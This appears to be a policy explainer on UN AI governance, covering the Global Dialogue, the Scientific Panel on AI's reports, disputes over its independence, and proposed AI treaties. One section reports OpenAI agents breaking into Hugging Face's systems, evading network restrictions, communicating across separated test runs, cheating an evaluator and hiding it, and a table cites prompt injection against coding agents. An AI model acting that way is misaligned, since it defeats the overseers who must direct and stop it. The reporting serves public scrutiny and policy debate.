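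Some of the Panel's supporters also made requests. The United Kingdom asked the members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue". In UN usage, capacity-building covers help with skills, equipment and institutions. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, and called for these countries to be fairly included in shaping AI governance.

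The Panel's members met in person for the first time in Madrid in April, and the United Nations scheduled the launch of their preliminary report for 1 July. They warned in the report that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Critics were disputing the Panel's independence within a week.

### What the Global Dialogue is for

The Assembly set up the Dialogue for discussing international cooperation and sharing good practice. It listed seven topics: safe, secure and trustworthy AI; gaps in countries' capacity; the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI; the compatibility of different approaches to governing it; human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models. The Dialogue is meant to help AI contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital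 divides, so it will spend much of its time on development, even though safety comes first on the list.

The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. Each meeting must include the Panel's report, discussions by theme, a session for senior government figures and a session with all kinds of participants. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They identify the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

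The formal launch took place in New York on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. The first co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They reduced the seven topics to four themes and held six months of consultations, which brought in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

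### Geneva, July 2026

Published attendance figures for the meeting on 6 and 7 July differ. The organisers' page, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists delegations from 163 countries. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil society alliance on digital policy, also gives 163 countries, with more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, also gives more than 4,200, but from nearly 170 states. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from FES Geneva, part of a German political foundation, gives around 4,000.

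Some of the difference may come from participants whose governments sent no delegation. About 30 member states did not attend, by the UN's count, so Tanner and colleagues overstate attendance when they write that all 193 sat at the same table. The meeting still included many more countries than the G7 or the earlier AI summits, and every government was invited.

Guterres opened the Dialogue by warning against letting the world "vibe-code" humanity's future, a reference to programmers who let AI write software they barely check. He proposed a pledge on child safety and called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject the Dialogue may not take up. The Scientific Panel then presented its report, and discussions of the four themes followed.

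Much of the meeting consisted of prepared national statements. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have taken more than 13 hours. On the second afternoon, the co-chairs were still working through speakers left over from the first day, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

The United States had called the Dialogue an overreach but still took part, though only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of the technology that preserve liberty. According to notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), she said AI was creating a new industry with large benefits if adoption was widespread. Attending carried little risk for a government opposed to global rules, because nobody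 asked it to sign anything.

China was more enthusiastic. Jia Guide, its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance, with a focus on capacity-building, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He described digital sovereignty as the right of countries to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, which was probably aimed at American pressure on countries that buy from Chinese suppliers. He also invited everyone to China's AI conference in Shanghai. Less than two weeks later, governments signed the agreement there to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a separate forum that China was building while supporting the UN as the main one.

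Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, spoke for the EU. He stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

Governments also differed over how much to talk about human rights. An analysis on EJIL: Talk! found that the statement by the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and that those by Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to AI "grounded in international human rights law". The analysis concludes that countries are divided over the need for a global approach based on human rights.

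That may be too strong a conclusion to draw from silence. Japan has long worked with the EU on AI principles, and Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, so a country's views can differ from those in a bloc's statement. Every government had also allowed human rights as a Dialogue topic in 2025. The omissions are better evidence of priorities than of opposition. Many developing countries prioritized access to AI, which the same scholars consider the theme most likely to produce real commitments.

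UN agencies did bring one practical product to the meeting, an expanded online directory of the UN's work on AI, with more than 1,000 entries. It came partly from a request the Assembly made in December 2025, in the outcome document of a review of UN work on the information society. The Assembly asked the working group led by ITU and UNESCO to map capacity-building on AI, look for gaps and report to the Global Dialogue. Mariya Gabriel of UNESCO told the meeting that 66 UN bodies were running 623 initiatives, and that only 87 of these involved more than one body. Governments looking for help can now use the directory to see what is on offer, but it doesn't provide funding for computing power.

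### What the co-chairs recorded

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. These correspond roughly to the four themes discussed in Geneva.

| Theme in Geneva | Closest area of agreement in the summary |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and effects of AI | AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access |
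| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment and cooperation are essential |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and compatible approaches | No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together |
| Human rights, transparency and human oversight | Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life |

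Almost any government could accept these points. The second calls for sustained investment without naming who should pay. None of the four points covers how to test dangerous AI systems or what their developers should do about them, although most groups outside government had put safety first in the consultations.

The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, as the resolution provides, and governments did not negotiate, vote on or sign it. The Geneva programme had no session for negotiating any text, whether on limits to frontier AI, inspections, incident reports or money for poorer countries. The four areas are therefore the two ambassadors' judgement of what they heard. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue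 on AI* (2026) points out. A treaty negotiation would have to settle all three.

### Complaints and replies

Five civil society coalitions jointly assessed the meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs and called the Dialogue an important start, but thought women and Indigenous peoples had too little part in it and that human rights came up unevenly across the themes. They also saw few chances for governments and other participants to talk directly to each other. Their requests for New York include help with visas for people from the global South, a fair share of plenary speaking roles for civil society, and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

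These problems are fairly easy to fix, but the coalitions' larger demands are harder to meet. They wanted the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on some kinds of AI, including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and systems that enable lethal force. They also urged the Dialogue to lay the groundwork for binding accountability standards. The Dialogue's mandate does not cover military weapons, however, and as a discussion forum it cannot bind anyone. The co-chairs could have recorded that many participants demanded bans, but they did not include bans among their four areas of agreement.

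Developing countries had a different complaint. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation that represents them, argued in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) that governments needed to carry out their existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress. The Dialogue has no fund and no system for tracking whether anyone keeps their commitments. The co-chairs accepted this argument, writing that countries need capacity and not just access, but they had no money to offer.

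The organisers mostly defended the process by pointing to its openness. López said its credibility came from an "open and participatory process", according to IT-Online, and on the opening day she told reporters that many member states had been "eager to finally have a say". The 1,500 submissions support her claim about the preparations, but the complaint was about the two days in Geneva, when participants had little opportunity to question governments.

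Expectations had also been high. Tammsaar hoped that Geneva would be "AI's San Francisco moment", after the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported that the process was meant to produce tangible outcomes. By that measure, a summary and a better directory are modest results, although the governments that wrote the resolution had asked only for a summary in the first year.

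Policy experts who met privately later in July took a middle view. Several called the result a glass half full, and more than one saw the meeting as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) links these mixed reactions to the inclusion of everyone, which makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes it harder to agree on anything specific.

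### The second Dialogue and the 2027 review

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The Scientific Panel will present its next annual report there, the first since its preliminary report of July 2026. In the meantime, it has started to publish thematic briefs.

Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors. The resolution requires them to hold consultations between governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Two ambassadors can summarise a discussion by themselves, but governments must agree on the wording of a common understanding. That wording doesn't have to include any commitments, so a vague text would satisfy the resolution.

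Child protection looks like the most promising subject for agreement. It was a recurring theme in Geneva, Guterres has proposed a pledge on it, and the leaders of the G7, including the United States, adopted a declaration on online safety for minors in June. Limits on frontier AI would be much harder to agree on. Each government can also try to weaken the text before accepting it, and the United States has already said it opposes the whole process.

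The understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. In its resolution, the Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue "annually" and set no final date, but it fixed venues only for 2026 and 2027. Some of the experts who met in July believed that the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more meeting. The Panel's position is safer because its members' terms run until 11 February 2029. Governments could also use the review to give the two bodies a regular budget or a wider task.

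Guterres, who promoted both bodies, will have left office by then. He steps down at the end of 2026 after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes his departure as coming at a critical moment for global AI governance. His successor will be responsible for the secretariat during the review and, if the Panel continues, will draw up the next list of 40 members.

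## Can a scientific panel change what governments do about AI?

The Scientific Panel can influence governments only if they choose to use its assessments. So far it has published a preliminary report on AI as a whole and a brief on AI agents. Panels on climate, ozone and biodiversity have done similar work for decades, and their record gives some idea of what to expect.

### The preliminary report

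The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members. They wrote it in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They assessed existing research and ran no new experiments. The report cites nearly 400 references and sorts its conclusions into seven domains.

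| Domain | One of the main findings |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | The length of certain software tasks that leading AI agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI built for one task brings measurable gains where local services can support it; in India it helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease |
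| The economy | Forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a rise in output of 5–7%, with far larger effects if AI automates most work |
| Security, systems and the environment | Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Additional training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones |
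| Culture, autonomy and child safety | In 11 countries of the global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes |
| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few come with evidence that they work |

The members also documented how few organisations control the technology. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. Private companies built 91% of that year's notable models. These companies also design most of the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The members wrote that without independent testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

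An education minister could draw conclusions from some of the evidence without advice from the Panel. In a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, but worse in a later assessment. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice, and this design reduced the harm to their later results.

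Other inferences are weaker. The members cite an American study that found that employment fell by about 15% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish research that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. They take the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, so the difference could also come from whom each study covered.

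The members listed seven areas in which they could not yet draw confident conclusions. They do not know whether time saved on individual tasks will lead to growth across an economy, how AI will change the labour market, or how much it raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. The other gaps concern the environment, AI's global supply chain, its long-term effects on people and societies, and whether governance instruments work. The last gap may be the most serious for a panel that advises governments, because it can tell them much less about which laws help than about what AI does.

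The members write little in the report about disagreement among themselves. They describe the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail. They do report disputes in the wider literature, for example that economists differ mainly over how labour markets will absorb AI and much less over how fast it will advance. But when they write that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", they give no level of confidence and do not say how many of the 40 members agree.

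The members also came close to giving advice. They wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and called a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". Both statements favour a course of action, though neither specifies a law for governments to pass. The speed of the work also caused smaller problems. In the executive summary, the count of new kinds of jobs starts in 1945, but in the economic chapter it starts in 1940. Outside reviewers would probably have caught this inconsistency. The Panel plans to consult outside experts more widely for its first full report in 2027.

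### The brief on AI agents

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its second publication on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* explains that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The Panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and wider research.

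Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The members gave no probability or date for a more severe loss of control. They also warned that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

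The members made no recommendations, but reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. They noted that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. This is a practical reason for countries to share incident reports, although the members left that conclusion to governments.

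In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected to the emphasis on the agents. They argued that OpenAI had given its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and failed to secure the system. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and words such as "cheat" shift the blame from the company to its software. They prefer to rely on corporate liability, which already gives governments grounds to act and does not depend on a disputed theory of catastrophe.

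The Panel had partly anticipated this. Its members said that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and that an agent's behaviour follows from a company's choices about training and deployment. They also discussed liability, but thought it hard to settle who caused a harm, what counts as reasonable care, and who pays when the losses are too large for one firm. The two explanations are compatible, since a careless company can also have an agent with a misaligned goal, but they lead to different policies. If carelessness is the main problem, courts and inspectors can deal with it now. If current training methods produce agents that deliberately evade controls, even a careful company might fail, and governments would need better safety research before they could write an adequate rule.

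### The dispute over independence

Four days after the brief appeared, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation reporting that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*).

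A conflict of interest does not prove that anyone altered a finding, and the September brief was unflattering to OpenAI. But money can also affect which subjects a panel chooses. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had already asked in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* why frontier AI and catastrophic risk received so much more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems. They noticed that these priorities matched the research interests of some of the most prominent members. They did not doubt the members' integrity, but without a published method for choosing topics, readers could not tell whether the ranking reflected the evidence or the members' interests. Virginia Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so she was not opposed to the idea.

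Four of the Panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The Panel has not published how much each gave or on what conditions. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, points out that Bengio also chairs an AI safety report commissioned by the British government, sits on the advisory board of a research funding programme and leads a project that the programme funds. Kahl complains that each role may follow its own rules while nobody checks how the roles fit together.

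The Panel's existing rules protect members best against direct orders. Members have the status of UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN can keep members' disclosures of their interests private. Other scientific bodies go further on disclosure. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews confidential forms.

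The Panel could fix some of this without permission. Tucker and colleagues suggested that it publish how it weighs evidence, keep records of its deliberations and print competing views side by side. Members could also release their own declarations voluntarily. Governments or UN staff would have to make other changes, such as setting up a committee that can exclude a member from a discussion, or a common fund in which no donor's money pays for a particular report.

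Rules cannot do much about how few people know frontier AI well. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended experts with no direct ties to industry or government, but the General Assembly did not require this. Companies build nearly all the leading models, so a panel without industry ties would exclude many of the people who have worked on them, and its evidence would still come largely from companies. Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel's members criticised developers for testing their own models and then relied on developers' results for many of their claims about what AI can do.

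Diplomats designing the Panel disagreed more about its independence from governments. Developing countries wanted governments to give it some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for political influence. Tony Oweke, who represented the developing countries in those talks and later wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis, argues that governments may ignore a panel that is too isolated from them and distrust one that they control. The richer countries mostly prevailed. Governments have no right to review or approve the Panel's findings, whereas they review the IPCC's draft reports and approve the summaries.

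### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC's members are 195 governments. It has three working groups, on the physical science of climate change, on its effects, and on ways to limit it. A major report goes through these steps:

1. Governments decide to commission the report. Experts draft an outline at a special meeting, and the governments approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. Scientists elected by the governments choose among the nominees, looking for a balance of expertise and regions. The authors are unpaid.
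3. The authors assess published research and write a first draft, which other experts review.
4. The authors revise the text and draft a short summary for policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both, and the authors have to answer every comment. Review editors check that they do.
5. Governments comment once more on the summary alone.
6. Delegates from the governments meet the authors and go through the summary line by line, usually for a week or more. They can change a sentence only by consensus, and the authors can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters.
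7. The governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing its chapters line by line.

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, who drew on more than 14,000 publications and answered about 78,000 comments. The report uses fixed terms for uncertainty, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, so a minister who reads the summary can tell a firm conclusion from a tentative one. This is much harder to do with the AI panel's first report.

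Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dismiss the science later, because its own delegates accepted each sentence. But any delegation can hold up a sentence, and delegations sometimes get inconvenient material removed. In 2014 governments removed several figures from the summary on limiting climate change because the figures grouped countries by income, which touched on who should cut emissions most. The figures remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

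The procedure is also slow. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. AI changes too fast for a cycle that long. If the length of tasks that agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would double about ten times in six years, growing more than a thousandfold. If it doubled every four months, it would double 18 times. Even between yearly reports, it would grow three to eight times, so the Panel needs its shorter briefs. However, the Council on Foreign Relations warns that these briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

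### Three other models

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is the body most similar to the IPCC. Governments founded it in 2012, choose its topics and approve its summaries line by line. Its assessments take about three years, less than the IPCC's, partly because each covers a narrower subject, such as pollinators or invasive species.

The ozone panels are quite different. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires its members to review those limits against current evidence at least every four years. Separate panels assess the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals. Governments receive the reports but do not edit them. The technology panel has long relied on engineers from industry because they knew which substitutes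 worked. Conflicts of interest are easier to manage here, because rival firms can check each other's claims and a substitute that does not work soon fails in use. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a company's claim that its AI is safe.

The International AI Safety Report already does much of what the Scientific Panel does. The British government commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs the report's secretariat with Mila, the research institute Bengio founded in Quebec. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them. About 100 experts contribute. An advisory group nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations comments on drafts, but the writers control the final text.

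| | Government approval | Speed | Scope | Independence | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel (AI) | None | One report a year, with briefs as needed | All non-military AI | Members disclose interests, but the UN need not publish them; relies partly on donations | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| IPCC (climate) | Line by line for summaries | Six to seven years | Climate science, effects and responses | A standing committee reviews confidential disclosures | 195 governments, with hundreds of volunteer authors |
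| IPBES (biodiversity) | Line by line for summaries | About three years | Biodiversity and what people gain from it | Governments set the rules on conflicts of interest | Nearly 150 governments, with volunteer authors |
| Ozone panels | None | At least every four years | The ozone layer, effects of its loss, and substitute technology | Experts control the text; some work in industry | Scientists, engineers and economists |
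| International AI Safety Report | None, though government nominees comment | Yearly, with shorter updates | General-purpose AI: abilities, risks and safeguards | Writers control the text; the British government commissions it and helps run it | A chair and about 100 experts |

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the Scientific Panel, and the two rely on much of the same research. The Panel cites the report as the source of its best-known warning, that clear evidence about AI may arrive too late to act on. Their agreement therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation. However, the Panel's members were put to a vote of the whole General Assembly, and the Panel pays more attention to languages, farming and development. These differences may matter most to governments that had little to do with the safety report, which was a British project.

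### Evidence that assessments change policy

Governments often act after a scientific assessment, but some of them would have acted anyway. The ozone case is unusually good evidence of an assessment's influence because one important company reversed its position within weeks. In early March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, which destroy ozone, told American senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. An international review organised by NASA then reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, including over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Before the end of the month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

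Governments moved quickly as well. The 1987 treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. After new assessments, its members agreed in 1990 to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. They could do this because the treaty allows them to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement. The assessments directly informed a decision that governments already had to consider.

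Governments also had other reasons to cut CFCs. British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and satellite images of it alarmed the public. DuPont was developing substitutes and stood to sell more of them once everyone had to give up CFCs. The assessments probably do more to explain the timing and strictness of the cuts than why governments were willing to make them.

Britain's net zero target looks like a similar case. In October 2018 the IPCC published a report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. A week later the British government asked its climate advisers whether it should set a tougher target, and in June 2019 Britain wrote net zero emissions by 2050 into law. The link is easy to trace, but ministers had announced in April 2018 that they would seek this advice once the report came out. They had also signed the Paris Agreement, renewable energy had become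 much cheaper, and large climate protests took place in London before the law passed. The report gave the government numbers and an occasion to act, but the government already leaned towards acting.

Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since the IPCC's first report in 1990. They might have risen faster without the IPCC, but decades of increasingly firm evidence were not enough to make the major emitters cut them quickly.

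Governments can approve the evidence and then resist its implications. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait took part in approving the summary of the 1.5°C report. At the UN climate conference two months later, they refused to "welcome" the report, and the conference welcomed only its "timely completion". All four are major oil producers, and the report implied a steep fall in oil use.

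The record on biodiversity is mixed. In 2019 IPBES warned that about a million species faced extinction, and governments cited its assessment in the global plan they adopted in 2022, which aims to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. But governments had adopted a similar plan in 2010, before IPBES existed, so they evidently did not need an IPBES assessment to set ambitious goals. By 2020 they had fully met none of the earlier plan's 20 targets, so a better test of IPBES will be whether it helps them meet the new ones.

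AI resembles oil more than CFCs in this respect. CFCs had a few large producers and workable substitutes, so the leading companies could profit from a ban. Nobody can offer a country a substitute for being ahead in AI. Governments can also accept the same finding and draw opposite conclusions from it. An official in Washington who reads that the United States has 75% of the largest clusters' computing power may want to protect that lead, while an official in Nairobi or Brasília may want to escape dependence on the United States.

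A warning can also fail even when the people who could act on it have heard it. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Bengio told a session with Singapore's digital minister and the head of Britain's AI Security Institute that autonomous agents with access to the internet and login details were a key emerging risk, and that agents could interact with each other. Three months later OpenAI's agents began doing much of what he had described. The company knew enough to prevent this, but no government had made it do so.

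### Has any government acted on the Panel's work?

No government appears to have credited the Panel for a new law, rule change or programme on AI. Germany, Japan and Spain have supported it with money or other help, but that doesn't show that the Panel has influenced them. By early December 2026 the preliminary report was only five months old and the brief less than three, so the lack of results is still weak evidence about the Panel's eventual influence.

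The closest responses have come from other public bodies. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), a UN agency, called for mandatory reporting in September, but it had its own reason to do so, because OpenAI had notified the agency of activity that targeted its system more than 16,000 times, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026). Lebanon's official human rights body, the National Human Rights Commission, responded more directly to the Panel's warning. Its *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026) discusses the warning as a question of human control and human rights. The commission can advise the Lebanese state but does not make its laws.

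The brief also reached some powerful people. Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security two days after it came out. The first steps towards a US-China incident hotline and the companies' voluntary accord came in the same month. Governments and companies had known about the escaped agents since July, though, so the Panel may not have prompted these moves.

The Panel could most plausibly make a difference soon in incident reporting. Reporting is less burdensome than a limit on frontier AI, a country can begin alone, and the Panel's argument that nobody sees enough incidents gives even rival governments a reason to exchange some reports. The Panel's influence would still be hard to isolate, because the European Union had decided to make providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents before the Panel existed, and the Advisory Body had proposed voluntary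 sharing in 2024. The evidence would be clearer if a government that had opposed such reporting changed its position after reading the Panel's work, as DuPont did on CFCs in 1988 after a scientific panel's report.

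## What would an AI treaty require of its members?

A government that joins a treaty on AI takes on duties under international law, whereas it can read the Scientific Panel's reports and do nothing. Treaty duties fall on states rather than companies, so if a treaty called for safety tests, OpenAI would have to run them only if an American law required it.

The AI treaties that governments and researchers have put forward differ widely in what they require of members. The Council of Europe has written one that protects people's rights when others use AI. Singapore has suggested a framework convention, which would set general aims and institutions and leave detailed duties to later agreements. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California have drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above a fixed size.

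### A treaty based on rights

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, requires the countries that join it to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. It also sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, and each country chooses the laws that put them into effect. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024.

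If a city's welfare office uses AI to decide whose benefits to cut, the member state must make sure that someone assesses the system's risks to people's rights and documents how the office uses it. A person who loses benefits must get enough information to contest the decision and be able to complain to a competent authority.

The duties are weaker if a bank uses the same software to refuse loans. The state must still address the risks, but it declares whether it will apply the convention's rules to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". This choice was a compromise, as American negotiators had pressed for a treaty that covered only public bodies. An intelligence agency could use the software without following the convention, because states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. Other human rights law still binds the agency. The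 treaty does not cover national defence at all.

Research is also exempt until a developer makes the system available for use, unless testing it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype. A lawyer could argue that a test loses the exemption if it can reach other people's computers. But even if the United States had ratified the convention, the outcome would depend on what it had promised to do about private companies.

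Members must maintain independent oversight at home and report on their progress within two years of joining. They face no foreign inspectors or fixed penalties. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, warned during the negotiations that provisions this general would lead countries to apply the convention differently.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union were among the convention's first ten signatories, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. China took no part in the negotiations. A signature mainly shows that a state intends to join, and the full duties come with ratification. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it had none a year after it opened for signature.

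Wider ratification would help people like the welfare claimant, but it would do little about the race between frontier developers. The convention sets no limit on what AI systems can do and leaves each government to decide whether any use of AI needs a ban or moratorium.

### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, urged governments at the General Assembly on 26 September 2026 to look at every option, including a possible "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", according to Garekar (2026) in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. This was more tentative than the headline suggests, because he asked governments to consider a treaty but did not present a text.

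Balakrishnan wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He thought the world might also need an institution to set common technical standards for AI, and gave the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA as examples. He did not want a pause, saying it was "too late to call for a halt" because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake for companies.

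Garekar compared the idea to the UN's climate convention. Governments adopted that treaty in 1992 and agreed on a general aim, regular reports and a yearly conference, but they set no binding cap on any country's emissions. The caps came in a separate agreement, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and covered only industrialised countries. The protocol took effect in 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

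An AI convention could grow in the same way. Members might first agree to keep frontier AI under human control and to report each year on how they test it. A later protocol could require them to exchange incident reports, and another could set common safety tests. A country willing to share reports but not to accept foreign tests could join only the first protocol.

This makes joining easy, but it also lets a state remain a member for decades without accepting any demanding duty. The delay can be shorter than it was with climate change. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained no limits on chemicals either, but governments agreed limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. That was easier, though, because substitutes for the chemicals existed.

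Several governments had already called for something similar that week. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, wanted a common international legal framework for AI. Finland and Norway led a declaration that AI must stay under human control. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) lists 22 countries behind it, while Garekar gives more than 20 countries plus the European Union. The signatories, including Singapore, called for governments to replace companies' self-regulation of frontier models with binding international oversight. The declaration is not binding, but it identifies governments that might start negotiating.

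President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI four days before Balakrishnan spoke. Other countries could still adopt a convention and use it to share evidence and incident reports, but it would not include the United States, which has by far the most computing power for AI.

The companies were more receptive than the president. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council on 23 September. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, all of which would fit into early protocols.

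Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, thought the week's appeals were welcome but not practical enough. He urged every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, stop AI from improving itself, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A government can do most of this without a treaty. But if a small country bans a company from its market, the company loses little income and the country loses the product, so small countries have more to gain from acting together.

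### Guterres's deadline and his successor

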